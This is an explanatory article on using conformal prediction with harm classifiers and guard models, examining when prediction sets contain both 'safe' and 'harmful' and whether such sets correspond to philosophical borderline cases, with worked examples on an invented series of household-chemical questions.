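# Conformal prediction sets that contain both "safe" and "harmful" as a definition of borderline cases

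## Harm classifiers, human review and vague words

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets a classifier give a set of labels instead of one, while keeping the share of sets that contain the correct label at a rate chosen in advance. When the classifier sorts texts into "safe" and "harmful", some sets contain both labels, and a company can send those texts to a human reviewer. These texts look much like what philosophers call borderline cases, such as a man who is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, or a question that is neither clearly harmful nor clearly harmless. How close the resemblance is depends on what the classifier's scores mean and where its labels come from.

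### What a harm classifier does

A harm classifier is a model that gives a text a harm score, a number *p* between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to carry the label "harmful". A rule then turns the score into a label, "safe" or "harmful". News sites run harm classifiers on readers' comments, and AI companies run them on users' requests to a chatbot and on the chatbot's replies.

The standard tool for classifying comments over the past decade was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that will probably make someone leave the discussion. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. It closes at the end of December 2026,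 according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. "Toxic" is used for comments much as "unsafe" is used for requests to a chatbot, and "harmful" can stand for both.

Classifiers for chatbot requests are usually called guard models. The Qwen team (2025) built one, Qwen3Guard, by further training a general language model on 1.19 million examples. It receives a written policy along with the text and gives its verdict as a word. Such a model can still supply a harm score. In *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, Yadav (2026) asked five guard models whether a text was harmful. The harm score was the probability each model gave to "yes" rather than "no".

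A graded series of questions about household chemicals makes a convenient example. The scores are invented.

| No. | Question to the chatbot | Harm score *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where should I keep bleach in a house with small children? | 0.02 |
| 2 | Which cleaning products should I never mix? | 0.10 |
| 3 | Why are the fumes from such a mixture dangerous? | 0.30 |
| 4 | Which of these mixtures is the most dangerous in a small bathroom? | 0.49 |
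| 5 | How long could a person breathe the fumes before they did lasting damage? | 0.51 |
| 6 | A request for ways to make the fumes stronger, with no reason given | 0.80 |
| 7 | A request for help in injuring someone with household products | 0.98 |

Question 1 is plainly safe and question 7 is plainly harmful. Each question is only a little more alarming than the one before it, and a worried parent could have typed any of the first five.

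The simplest rule for turning scores into labels is a single cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.5, the chatbot answers question 4 and refuses question 5, although their scores are nearly the same (0.49 and 0.51). It also refuses question 7, which scores 0.98. A slight rewording of question 4 might well raise its score above 0.5.

Nor is there anything natural about 0.5. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, point out that classifiers often return scores precisely so that different users can apply different cut-offs. One way to choose is by cost. Suppose that leaving a harmful text up costs *C*<sub>fn</sub> (a false negative) and removing a safe one costs *C*<sub>fp</sub> (a false positive). If *p* is a trustworthy probability, leaving the text up has an expected cost of *C*<sub>fn</sub> × *p*, and removing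 it has an expected cost of *C*<sub>fp</sub> × (1 − *p*). The two are equal at

*p* = *C*<sub>fp</sub> / (*C*<sub>fn</sub> + *C*<sub>fp</sub>).

Yadav treats a missed harm as five times as bad as a wrongful removal, which puts the cut-off at 1/6, or about 0.17. Under that rule the chatbot would refuse question 3 as well, even though the classifier's output for it is the same. The refusal results from a decision about how much each kind of mistake matters.

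The calculation needs a score that is a real probability, and many scores are not. Hartmann and colleagues argue that a Perspective score does not measure how common harm is, how severe it is, or how many people would agree that it is present. Jigsaw scaled the scores against a collection of texts that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real comment section. Its published guidance on cut-offs applied only to particular tasks and collections of text, and researchers mostly chose their own cut-offs for each study without recording why. Question 5's score of 0.51 may therefore mean only that the classifier ranks it slightly above question 4, not that it has a 51% chance of being harmful.

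### Where the labels come from

A classifier learns "harmful" from labelled examples, and the labelling normally starts from a written policy. Qwen's policy lists nine categories, including violence, which covers detailed instructions or advice on how to commit violent acts. Question 7 fits that category fairly clearly. Question 5 is harder to label because it asks for a fact about poisoning without indicating what the fact is for.

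Raters, who are usually paid workers and increasingly also language models, read each item and vote. They often disagree. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) traces the disagreement to three sources. Some raters misread the task, for example by judging the user's request instead of the chatbot's reply. Sometimes the policy has a gap. For example, a ban on "offensive language" leaves unclear whether a teacher may quote it. And sometimes raters understand both the task and the policy but hold different views about what is harmful. The paper adds that the last two sources are hard to separate, because closing a gap in a policy often means favoring one view of what is harmful. Majority vote usually settles these disagreements, which leaves one label per item and no record of why the raters disagreed.

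The Civil Comments dataset is a large-scale example of the procedure. When Civil Comments, a commenting plugin for independent news sites, shut down in 2017, it left its public comments in an open archive. According to TensorFlow's catalogue, they came from about 50 English-language sites between 2015 and 2017. Jigsaw had raters judge the roughly two million comments. Borkan and colleagues report that each rater chose between "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" and "Not Toxic". Three to ten people read a typical comment, and thousands read a few of them, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. The raters saw each comment on its own, without the one it replied to.

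The dataset records the result as a rater share, the fraction of raters who called the comment toxic. *Reading Between the Demographic Lines (2020)* gives two examples. A comment asking who would read a book by a woman has a rater share of 0.83, and one asking why someone assumed that the nurses in a story were women has a rater share of 0.

Most classifiers need yes-or-no labels to learn from, so developers convert the rater share into what is loosely called a majority label, which is "toxic" if the share is 0.5 or more and "not toxic" otherwise. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* gives this as the rule for the public competition built on the data. Under this rule, 8% of the 1.8 million comments that Borkan and colleagues analysed count as toxic. This second cut-off, applied to people's judgements, is coarse. Some comments had only four raters,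 and such a comment counts as toxic if two of them call it toxic, which is not a majority. With ten raters, one changed vote can move a comment from 0.4 to 0.5 and change its label. The "Hard to Say" votes are the closest thing in the procedure to a rater reporting a borderline case, but the version of the data that TensorFlow distributes has no column for them.

The rater share and the harm score are easy to confuse because both are numbers between 0 and 1. The rater share is the fraction of raters who called an item harmful, while the harm score is a model's estimate. Yadav found a sarcastic comment about women that a commercial model scored at 0.96, although the rater share was 0.40 and the majority label was "not toxic".

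Some developers keep a category for borderline cases instead of settling them by majority vote. *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate (2025)* describes raters who score chatbot replies on a scale that runs up to 10, with 5 and 6 for borderline assistance. The raters were told to put doubtful cases in that band, and items with large discrepancies went to a second round of human review. Qwen added a third label, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness may depend on context or on whose policy applies. Few examples had that label, so the team used models to label more. It trained pairs of models on different mixtures of safe and unsafe examples, one to be strict and one to be lenient, and labeled an item controversial when the two disagreed. The label therefore partly reflects disagreement between classifiers, which may not match disagreement between people.

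A guard model's test score can depend heavily on whether its middle category counts as safe or unsafe. Qwen tested its largest guard model on several public collections of labelled requests, once with "controversial" counted as unsafe and once with it counted as safe. It used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and is high only when a classifier catches most unsafe items and raises few false alarms. On ToxicChat, the model scored 68.9 when controversial items counted as unsafe and 82.8 when they counted as safe. On Aegis, the corresponding scores were 91.4 and 76.0. The most likely explanation is that the people who labelled the two collections drew the line between safe and unsafe in different places.

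### Escalation

A system can escalate an item, which means passing it to a human reviewer or a stronger model instead of acting on it automatically. Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* documents a simple version. A comment with a Perspective score above 0.8 goes back to its writer for rewording, and if the new wording still scores above 0.8, a moderator decides. Reviewers' time is limited, so escalation is useful only if the system picks the right items.

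### Vague words

"Harmful" is a vague predicate, so it would be hard to apply even if every rater were careful and every classifier well trained. A vague predicate has no evident sharp boundary and has borderline cases, to which it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The standard example, which Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* also uses, is "tall". A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Measuring him to the nearest millimetre does not help, because his height is not in doubt.

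Unlike "tall", "harmful" doesn't run along a single scale. The entry on vagueness in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that some words leave open which features matter, how to weigh them, and how much of each is enough. For the household-chemical questions, the features might include how dangerous the information is, how likely the asker is to misuse it, and how easily anyone could find it elsewhere. Two sensible people could agree on all three for question 5 and still disagree about the verdict. A written policy leaves less room for such disagreement but doesn't eliminate it, because if the policy forbids "detailed" instructions, for example, someone still has to judge which instructions count as detailed.

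Philosophers call the whole range of a vague predicate's borderline cases its penumbra. In the chemical series, questions 4 and 5 are good candidates for the penumbra of "harmful", and perhaps 3 and 6 are too. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the word in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958) for cases that a legal rule does not settle. His example was a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly forbids a car, but it is unclear whether it forbids a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. In a passage reprinted in Harvard's *Legal Theory*, Hart says that general words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases". His opponent Lon Fuller denied even the core. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Fuller thought the language of a rule never settles a case by itself. Content policies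 are rules of the same kind, and their raters often face debatable cases like Hart's.

The items that get two-label sets may not be the ones in the penumbra. A badly trained classifier could give both labels to question 1, which nobody thinks is borderline, and a confident one could give a score of 0.96 to a comment that human readers disagree about. This leaves two questions. The first is whether the two-label set is a good trigger for escalation, so that reviewers catch the mistakes that matter without getting more items than they can handle. The second is whether the items that get both labels are borderline cases in the philosophers' sense, or only ones that a particular classifier failed to identify as safe or harmful.

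## How a conformal predictor comes to output both labels

A conformal predictor checks the labels "safe" and "harmful" separately, whereas a single cut-off forces a choice between them. The predictor keeps a label if the text scores roughly as texts with that label do. It can therefore output both labels or neither.

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed conformal prediction in the 1990s, according to Bellotti and Zhao's *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025). The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, divides the labelled data in two. One part trains the classifier, and the other, the calibration set, determines the cut-offs.

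A conformal predictor outputs a set of candidates for one correct label. *Set-valued classification* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes this from multi-label classification, in which an item such as a Wikipedia article can belong to several categories at once. Every item in a calibration set has exactly one label, so a two-label set means that the procedure has ruled out neither "safe" nor "harmful", not that the text is both.

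### Finding the cut-off

*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes the procedure for any number of labels. The user starts with a trained classifier and *n* calibration examples not used in training, and chooses a tolerable error rate α, such as 0.10.

1. For each calibration example, take one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. This number is the example's nonconformity score. For a harmful text with harm score *p* it is 1 − *p*, and for a safe text it is *p*. It is high when the classifier was badly wrong.
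2. Sort the *n* nonconformity scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank *k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the cut-off, *q*.
3. For a new text, work out the nonconformity score that each label would have if it were the correct one: 1 − *p* for "harmful" and *p* for "safe". Output every label whose score does not exceed *q*.

With 199 calibration examples and α = 0.10, the rank is 200 × 0.90 = 180. Suppose the 180th smallest score is 0.62. Question 4 in the household-chemicals series has a harm score of 0.49, so "harmful" scores 0.51 and "safe" scores 0.49. Both are below 0.62, so the output is {safe, harmful}. Question 7 has a harm score of 0.98, so "harmful" scores 0.02 and "safe" scores 0.98, and the output is {harmful}.

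The calibration set can be too small to exclude either label. With eight examples and α = 0.10, the formula sets the cut-off at the ninth-smallest score, but there are only eight scores. The procedure then treats the cut-off as infinite and outputs both labels for every text.

### Why the set contains the correct label

The procedure guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α, where coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct label. Angelopoulos and Bates reproduce the proof, which relies only on counting ranks.

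Add the new text to the *n* calibration examples and give it the nonconformity score of its own correct label. Nobody knows that label yet, but the text has one. Now assume exchangeability, which means that the *n* + 1 items could come in any order without changing their joint probability. The new text is then no more likely to have the highest score than any other item is, or the second highest, or the lowest. Leaving ties aside, its score is equally likely to take each of the *n* + 1 ranks, so the chance that it is no higher than the *k*-th smallest calibration score is

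*k* / (*n* + 1) = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉ / (*n* + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

The correct label is in the set exactly when its score is no higher than that cut-off, so this is also the chance that the set contains the correct label. For 199 examples and α = 0.10, that chance is 180/200, or 90%. The formula has *n* + 1 rather than *n* because the new text also has a place in the ranking.

The argument does not depend on how good the classifier is. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if its scores were random noise, the sets would contain a random selection of labels, but one large enough to reach the target coverage. A bad classifier makes the sets bigger or less sensible but does not lower their coverage.

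Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than the usual statistical one that items are independent draws from the same source. If a researcher shuffles a fixed archive of comments, calibrates on the first 199 and predicts the next one, the draws are not independent, because a comment can't be drawn twice. But every order is equally likely, so the proof still holds. Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*, show that the proof needs no other assumption about the data. The proof fails if the calibration examples were also used to train the classifier, because the classifier will have partly memorised their labels. Their nonconformity scores will then be too low, and a new text will rank near the top too often.

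### Separate cut-offs for harmful and safe texts

One cut-off for all texts works badly when harmful texts are rare. Only 8% of the comments in Civil Comments count as toxic, so a predictor could leave "harmful" out of the set for every toxic comment, cover 98% of the others, and still reach 90% coverage overall. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) gives a simulated example in which one class makes up 95% of the data, and coverage is almost complete for that class but can be very low for the rare one.

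The remedy is class-conditional coverage, which holds separately for truly harmful and truly safe texts. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) adapted the split method to provide it and illustrated the approach on a standard spam-filtering dataset. The user groups the calibration examples by their correct label and computes a cut-off for each group. A new text has no label to determine which cut-off applies, so the predictor tests each candidate label against that label's own cut-off.

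In terms of the harm score, the rule becomes simple. Let *q*<sub>h</sub> be the cut-off from the harmful examples and *q*<sub>s</sub> the cut-off from the safe ones. "Harmful" goes into the set when 1 − *p* ≤ *q*<sub>h</sub>, which is the same as *p* ≥ 1 − *q*<sub>h</sub>. "Safe" goes in when *p* ≤ *q*<sub>s</sub>. Writing *t*<sub>h</sub> for 1 − *q*<sub>h</sub> and *t*<sub>s</sub> for *q*<sub>s</sub>:

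- "harmful" is in the set when *p* ≥ *t*<sub>h</sub>;
- "safe" is in the set when *p* ≤ *t*<sub>s</sub>.

With 199 calibration examples in each class and α = 0.10, the rank is again 180. The 180th of 199 scores is the 20th from the other end, so *t*<sub>h</sub> is the 20th lowest harm score among the harmful examples, and 19 harmful examples score below it. Likewise, *t*<sub>s</sub> is the 20th highest harm score among the safe examples, and 19 safe examples score above it.

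If the cut-off *t*<sub>h</sub> is below *t*<sub>s</sub>, every text with a harm score from *t*<sub>h</sub> to *t*<sub>s</sub> gets both labels. If *t*<sub>s</sub> is below *t*<sub>h</sub>, texts with scores between them get neither label, which is called the empty set. The table shows the results for the seven questions about household chemicals under two invented pairs of cut-offs.

| No. | Harm score *p* | *t*<sub>h</sub> = 0.30, *t*<sub>s</sub> = 0.62 | *t*<sub>h</sub> = 0.70, *t*<sub>s</sub> = 0.40 |
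|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | {safe} | {safe} |
| 2 | 0.10 | {safe} | {safe} |
| 3 | 0.30 | {safe, harmful} | {safe} |
| 4 | 0.49 | {safe, harmful} | empty |
| 5 | 0.51 | {safe, harmful} | empty |
| 6 | 0.80 | {harmful} | {harmful} |
| 7 | 0.98 | {harmful} | {harmful} |

The first pair could come from a classifier that mixes up the two groups fairly often, since a tenth of the harmful examples score below about 0.30 and a tenth of the safe ones score above about 0.62. The second pair could come from a classifier that separates the groups well. Questions 4 and 5 have the same scores in both columns, but their prediction sets go from containing both labels to containing neither.

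A given pair of cut-offs can produce two-label sets or empty sets, but not both, because a two-label set requires a *p* with *t*<sub>h</sub> ≤ *p* ≤ *t*<sub>s</sub> and an empty set requires a *p* with *t*<sub>s</sub> < *p* < *t*<sub>h</sub>. Sadinle and colleagues prove this for any two-class predictor that puts cut-offs on the class probabilities. If the cut-offs coincide, only single-label sets remain. The cut-offs fix where the band between them lies, but the number of texts that fall in it depends on which texts arrive once the system is in use, as Zwart (2026) notes in *Conformal Tradeoffs*.

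Separate cut-offs need more data. At the toxicity rate in Civil Comments, a random sample would have to contain about 2,500 comments to include 199 toxic ones. If a sample contained only eight toxic comments, "harmful" would go into every set at α = 0.10.

### Empty sets from a good classifier

Empty sets result from asking for less coverage than the classifier could provide. If a classifier is right 97% of the time and the target is 90%, the procedure sets cut-offs strict enough to exclude some correct answers. Every text has a correct label, so an empty set is always an error. *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) gives the extreme case, in which α is 0.20 and 20% of the sets are empty. The empty sets then account for all the errors that α allows, and most of the remaining predictions should be correct.

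Sadinle and colleagues consider two ways to remove the gap. One is to fill it with the answer of an ordinary classifier. For two classes, this adds the fewest labels because it creates no two-label sets, and it can only raise coverage. It would also make question 4 "safe" and question 5 "harmful", as the single cut-off at 0.5 did. The other way is to relax the cut-offs until the gap closes, which can be done directly by choosing a smaller α. If α is small enough, the rules overlap and two-label sets appear.

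### How the classifier decides whether there are two-label sets

The connection with the classifier's accuracy is easiest to see with one pooled cut-off *q*. The set includes "harmful" when *p* ≥ 1 − *q* and "safe" when *p* ≤ *q*, so it can include both only if *q* is at least 0.5. A calibration example has a nonconformity score above 0.5 exactly when the classifier gave the correct label a probability below one half, which means it got the example wrong. With 199 calibration examples and α = 0.10, *q* is the 180th smallest score. If the classifier got at least 180 examples right, an error rate of at most about 9.5%, then *q* is below 0.5 and no text gets both labels.

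Once the error rate falls below about α, the predictor outputs no two-label sets, however debatable the texts are. Suppose a company improves its classifier from 12% errors to 8% and keeps α at 0.10. Its two-label sets all disappear, though users are asking the same questions as before. If it then lowers α to 0.05, two-label sets come back. Something similar happens with a separate cut-off for each class. If the error rate in each class is below about α, *t*<sub>h</sub> is above 0.5 and *t*<sub>s</sub> is below it, which leaves a gap between the two labels' score ranges, so no text gets both labels.

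A bad classifier can cause a conformal predictor to output both labels even when no case is borderline. In *A critical assessment of conformal prediction methods applied in binary classification settings*, Krstajic (2020) criticizes a worked example from drug discovery in which a model assigned 21 chemical compounds to one of two classes. Krstajic calculated that the model was right on only 52% of them, about as good as tossing a coin, and doubted that anyone would use it. When the sets are computed from the published probabilities with separate cut-offs for the two classes, all 21 compounds get both labels at α = 0.10, and 16 do at α = 0.20.

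The number of two-label sets also depends on the nonconformity score. With the score used so far and a pooled cut-off, a classifier that gets 10 of 199 calibration texts wrong yields no two-label sets at α = 0.10. Angelopoulos and Bates also describe adaptive prediction sets, in which a label's score is its own probability plus that of every likelier label. With only two labels, a correctly classified text scores the probability of its top label, and a misclassified text scores 1. The cut-off is the 180th smallest score, which here is the tenth-highest confidence among the 189 correctly classified texts. The version that avoids empty sets returns both labels whenever the classifier's confidence is below that cut-off, which happens for about 95% of texts. A randomised version returns both labels less often, but according to Angelopoulos and Bates people usually leave the randomisation out.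 *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) instead proposes a score designed to produce more single-label sets at the same coverage.

Adaptive prediction sets were designed for problems with many labels, and few people would choose the plain version for a harm classifier. Still, all of these methods meet the same coverage target on the same texts, and the share of texts that get both labels ranges from none to nearly all, depending on the method.

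### Conformal p-values

There is another way to write the method, which shows how a single text depends on α. For each candidate label, count the calibration examples with that label whose nonconformity scores are at least as high as the new text's, add one for the new text itself, and divide by the number of examples plus one. The result is a conformal p-value:

*v*<sub>y</sub> = (1 + number of examples labelled *y* that score at least as high) / (*n*<sub>y</sub> + 1).

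A small p-value (the "p" does not refer to the harm score *p*) means that the text would be an unusual member of the class. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) defines p-values within each label in this way. The prediction set contains every label whose p-value exceeds α.

The p-values give the same sets as the cut-offs, and *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth* (2023) proves this for the pooled version. With 199 examples, a p-value is above 0.10 exactly when at least 20 of them score at least as high as the new text, which is the same as the new text's score being no higher than the 180th smallest.

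Take question 5, with its harm score of 0.51, and the first pair of cut-offs in the table. Suppose that 45 of the 199 harmful examples have harm scores of 0.51 or less, and that 29 of the 199 safe examples have harm scores of 0.51 or more. The p-value for "harmful" is 46/200 = 0.23, and the p-value for "safe" is 30/200 = 0.15. The set then changes with α as follows:

- α below 0.15: {safe, harmful};
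- α from 0.15 up to 0.23: {harmful};
- α of 0.23 or more: empty.

Every text whose two p-values differ goes through these stages in this order. With 199 examples, no p-value can be below 1/200, so any α under 0.005 gives every text both labels, even question 1, about storing bleach. Saying that question 5 "gets a two-label set" without stating α is therefore incomplete.

Tibshirani and colleagues treat conformal prediction as a statistical test. The test tentatively gives the new text a label, adds it to the calibration examples and checks whether the whole collection still looks exchangeable. A label stays in the set unless the test rejects it. A two-label set therefore means that the test rejected neither label, and a test can fail to reject a wrong label simply because it is weak. The drug-discovery model's scores, for example, carried so little information that the test could not reject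 any label.

### Texts that fit both labels and texts that fit neither

A classifier's prediction for a text may be uncertain for two reasons. The text may resemble both harmful and safe examples (ambiguity), or it may resemble nothing in the training data (novelty). In *Classification with Reject Option*, Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025) link these reasons to the two unhelpful outputs of a two-class conformal predictor. They interpret a two-label set as ambiguity, because both labels fit too well to exclude, and an empty set as novelty, because neither fits well enough to include.

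An empty set doesn't show that an item is novel if the predictor relies on the harm score alone. Questions 4 and 5 are not novel, but they got empty sets from the second pair of cut-offs in the table because their middling scores fell in the gap between the cut-offs. Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019) make the general point in *Cautious Deep Learning* that when a method puts cut-offs on the probability of each label, the items most likely to get an empty set are those for which all the labels are equally probable, even though these items ought to get every label. Sadinle and colleagues found the same in a simulation with three classes, where the empty region included truly ambiguous points.

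Novel texts can cause the opposite error. A request in a private code that the classifier has never seen still gets a harm score, which could well be 0.03 or 0.97, and the predictor would then output a single label. Krstajic raises a version of this objection. People often describe a nonconformity score as a measure of how different an item is from the training examples, and Krstajic doesn't see how a predicted probability could measure that.

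The reason it can't is visible in Bayes' rule. Write *f*<sub>h</sub> for the density of harmful texts around a given text, which is roughly how common such texts are among harmful ones, and *f*<sub>s</sub> for the density of safe texts. If the two classes are equally frequent, an ideal harm score is

*p* = *f*<sub>h</sub> / (*f*<sub>h</sub> + *f*<sub>s</sub>).

Suppose both densities are 0.4 for one text and 0.000001 for another. The first is a familiar kind of text, equally common among safe and harmful texts. The second is unlike both the safe texts and the harmful ones. Dividing by the sum of the densities cancels out how common each text is overall, so both have a harm score of exactly 0.5 and no cut-offs on *p* can separate them.

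Hechtlinger and colleagues therefore put the cut-offs on the densities themselves. For each class, they set the cut-off at a density that a share 1 − α of the class's calibration examples reach, and they include the label when the new text's density under that class reaches it. If the cut-off were 0.05 for both classes, the first text would get both labels and the second would get neither. The same predictor can output both kinds of set, each with its intended meaning.

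They tried this on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, estimating the densities from features that a neural network had extracted. They gave the predictor 100 images of random noise, and all 100 got empty sets, even with α at only 0.01, a low setting that makes labels harder to exclude. They also tried 11 paintings by Jackson Pollock with α = 0.5, and again every set was empty. About a quarter of ordinary ImageNet photographs also got empty sets at that α, so one empty set would be weak evidence, but 11 out of 11 is unlikely to be chance. A standard classifier gave seven of the paintings a probability above 0.5 for a single category, such as "ant" or "poncho".

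Because the approach estimates each class separately, it ignores information about how the classes differ. Choosing the category with the highest density was right for 72% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 79% for the network that supplied the features. An empty set still does not prove that an input is novel, since each class's cut-off excludes a share α of that class's own members. When Hechtlinger and colleagues classified photographs of celebrities as male or female, the share of empty sets was close to α on photographs from the same collection as the training data, and nearly all the errors were empty sets. A harm classifier that used densities with α = 0.10 might likewise return an empty set for up to a tenth of ordinary texts.

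Another option is to keep the harm score and use a second model to detect unfamiliar inputs. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a system that runs this detector first and returns the empty set if its score is too high. All other inputs get an ordinary prediction set, built to always contain at least one label. The user sets two error rates, for example so that the detector wrongly flags at most 5% of familiar inputs and the sets for unflagged inputs contain the correct label 90% of the time. Empty sets then come only from the detector and two-label sets only from the classifier.

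## What the coverage guarantee promises

With α = 0.10, a conformal predictor's sets contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, whatever classifier it uses. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because the 90% is an average over many texts and many possible calibration sets, and because every two-label set counts as a success.

### What the 90% is an average over

The probability is taken over everything random in the procedure, including the calibration examples, the new text and its label, as Tibshirani and colleagues point out. Suppose a company repeats the procedure many times. Each time, it collects 199 fresh labelled examples, computes the cut-offs, draws one new text and checks whether the set contains the correct label. In the long run, the set contains the correct label in at least 90% of the repetitions.

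In practice, a company calibrates once and then applies the same cut-offs to thousands of texts. Its coverage is then a fixed number that depends on which calibration examples it happened to draw. Angelopoulos and Bates give Vovk's result for the distribution of this number. If no scores are tied, it is a beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − *l* and *l*, where *l* is (*n* + 1)α rounded down. For 199 examples and α = 0.10, the parameters are 180 and 20. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation about 0.02, so one company might get 87% coverage and another 93%. With 1,000 examples, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%.

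A company that wants assurance about its own cut-offs can set a higher coverage target than it needs. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe a correction for independent examples, which lowers α by √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*). The cut-offs then reach the original target with probability at least 1 − δ. To be 95% sure of 90% coverage with 1,000 examples, the company would lower α by about 0.039, from 0.1 to 0.061. With 199 examples it would have to use α = 0.013, which would produce many more two-label sets.

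### The base-rate trap

Average coverage also pools safe and harmful texts. If 5% of texts are harmful, a system that always answers {safe} has 95% average coverage but never identifies a harmful text.

A single cut-off can handle rare harmful texts badly, and a useless classifier shows the extreme case. Suppose the classifier gives every text a harm score of 0.05. Of 199 calibration examples, about 189 are safe, with a nonconformity score of 0.05, and about 10 are harmful, with a score of 0.95. The cut-off is the 180th smallest score, which is 0.05. Every new text therefore gets a set containing only "safe", because "safe" scores 0.05 and "harmful" scores 0.95.

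Calibrating each class separately removes this problem. All the harmful calibration examples have a harm score of 0.05, so a new text with that score looks like a typical harmful text, and "harmful" stays in its set. "Safe" stays in for the same reason. Every text therefore gets both labels, which is the right output for a classifier that can't tell texts apart.

Class-conditional coverage limits how often sets omit the correct label in each class. If 10,000 texts include 500 harmful ones and α is 0.10 for both classes, then on average at most 50 harmful texts get a set without "harmful", and at most 950 of the 9,500 safe texts get a set without "safe". But these limits apply to texts grouped by their correct label, which the operator doesn't know, not to texts grouped by the set they received. Suppose the predictor reaches both limits and outputs no empty sets. Then 950 safe texts and at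 most 450 harmful ones get {harmful}. If the operator removed everything marked {harmful}, more than two-thirds of the removed texts would be safe, even though coverage is 90% in each class.

Coverage can likewise be poor for any small group even when average coverage meets the target. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the same remedy, which is to calibrate separately for each group that developers can identify in advance, such as comments in one language.

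### Coverage for a single text

Someone who sends question 5 from the household-chemicals series, about how long a person could breathe the fumes, might want a 90% guarantee for that specific question. This per-item coverage would mean that for every possible text, the set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. The probability has to come mostly from the random draw of calibration data, because once the cut-offs are fixed, question 5 always gets the same set. If its correct label is also settled, that set is either right or wrong.

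No method can guarantee per-item coverage for all data distributions and still be useful. Tibshirani and colleagues prove that any method with this guarantee produces sets at least as large, on average, as those of a procedure that ignores the text and outputs every label with probability 1 − α and no labels otherwise. With two labels and α = 0.10, the sets for any given text must average at least 1.8 labels, so at least 80% of them must contain both labels. This is true even of question 1, about where to store bleach. The theorem assumes that the exact text has zero probability of appearing in the calibration set, which is nearly true of long requests.

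The calibration data contain no information about the label of a text they don't include, unless one assumes that similar texts have similar labels. Suppose two worlds are identical except that the correct label of question 5 is "harmful" in one and "safe" in the other. If the calibration set never includes question 5, it looks the same in both worlds, so the method must behave the same way in both. To reach 90% coverage on question 5 in both worlds, the method has to include "harmful" at least 90% of the time and "safe" at least 90% of the time, so its prediction set for that question must contain at least 1.8 labels on average.

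Strong assumptions make per-item coverage possible. In ordinary linear regression with normally distributed errors, the textbook prediction interval has the right coverage at every point, but nobody has a comparably simple model of harmful requests. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) describes a general choice between assuming some structure in the data and accepting a guarantee that holds only as the data grow without limit. Its method gives more weight to calibration examples near the new one. If the data vary smoothly, the method's error shrinks at the rate (log *n* / *n*)<sup>*s*/(2*s* + *d*)</sup>, where *n* is the number of calibration examples, *d* is the number of features and *s* measures smoothness. With *s* = 1 and a million examples, the rate is about 0.06 for two features and about 0.9 for a hundred, ignoring constants. Language models typically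 represent a text by hundreds or thousands of features, so the method would be of little use on them unless that number were reduced.

Most methods in this area keep the average guarantee and aim for approximately correct per-item coverage, according to *A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026). One approach is to guarantee coverage across features chosen in advance. Ye, Pan and Li (2026), in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*, point out that a single cut-off covers hard prompts too rarely and easy ones too often. Their method computes a cut-off for each prompt from its features. If a feature marks a group, such as prompts in French, that group gets its own guarantee, but groups that no feature marks do not. They applied the method to sets of sampled answers that should include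 at least one correct answer. In a simulation with ten levels of difficulty, the single cut-off gave coverage below the target on hard prompts, while their method stayed close to the target at every level.

In *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors*, Colombo (2026) derives a guarantee without choosing features or assuming anything about how the data are distributed. For any δ, at least a share 1 − δ of inputs have coverage of 1 − α/δ or more. This follows because the average miss rate is at most α, and if more than a share δ of inputs had miss rates above α/δ, the average would exceed α. With α = 0.10, at least half of all texts have coverage of 80% or more, and at least 80% of texts have coverage of 50% or more. A company that wants 90% coverage for 90% of its texts would need α = 0.01.

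Colombo also gives a tighter bound that uses the variance of coverage between inputs. At α = 0.05, the simple bound guarantees only that at least 90% of inputs have at least 50% coverage. With a variance of 0.01, which is typical of Colombo's estimates on four datasets, the tighter bound raises that 50% to 65%. Neither bound identifies which inputs have poor coverage, so the person who asked question 5 can't use them to rule out poor coverage for that question.

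### Two-label sets are never wrong

A two-label set always contains the correct label, because there are only two labels. All the errors that α allows must therefore occur in the other sets. If no sets are empty, these errors all occur in single-label sets, which a system acts on automatically.

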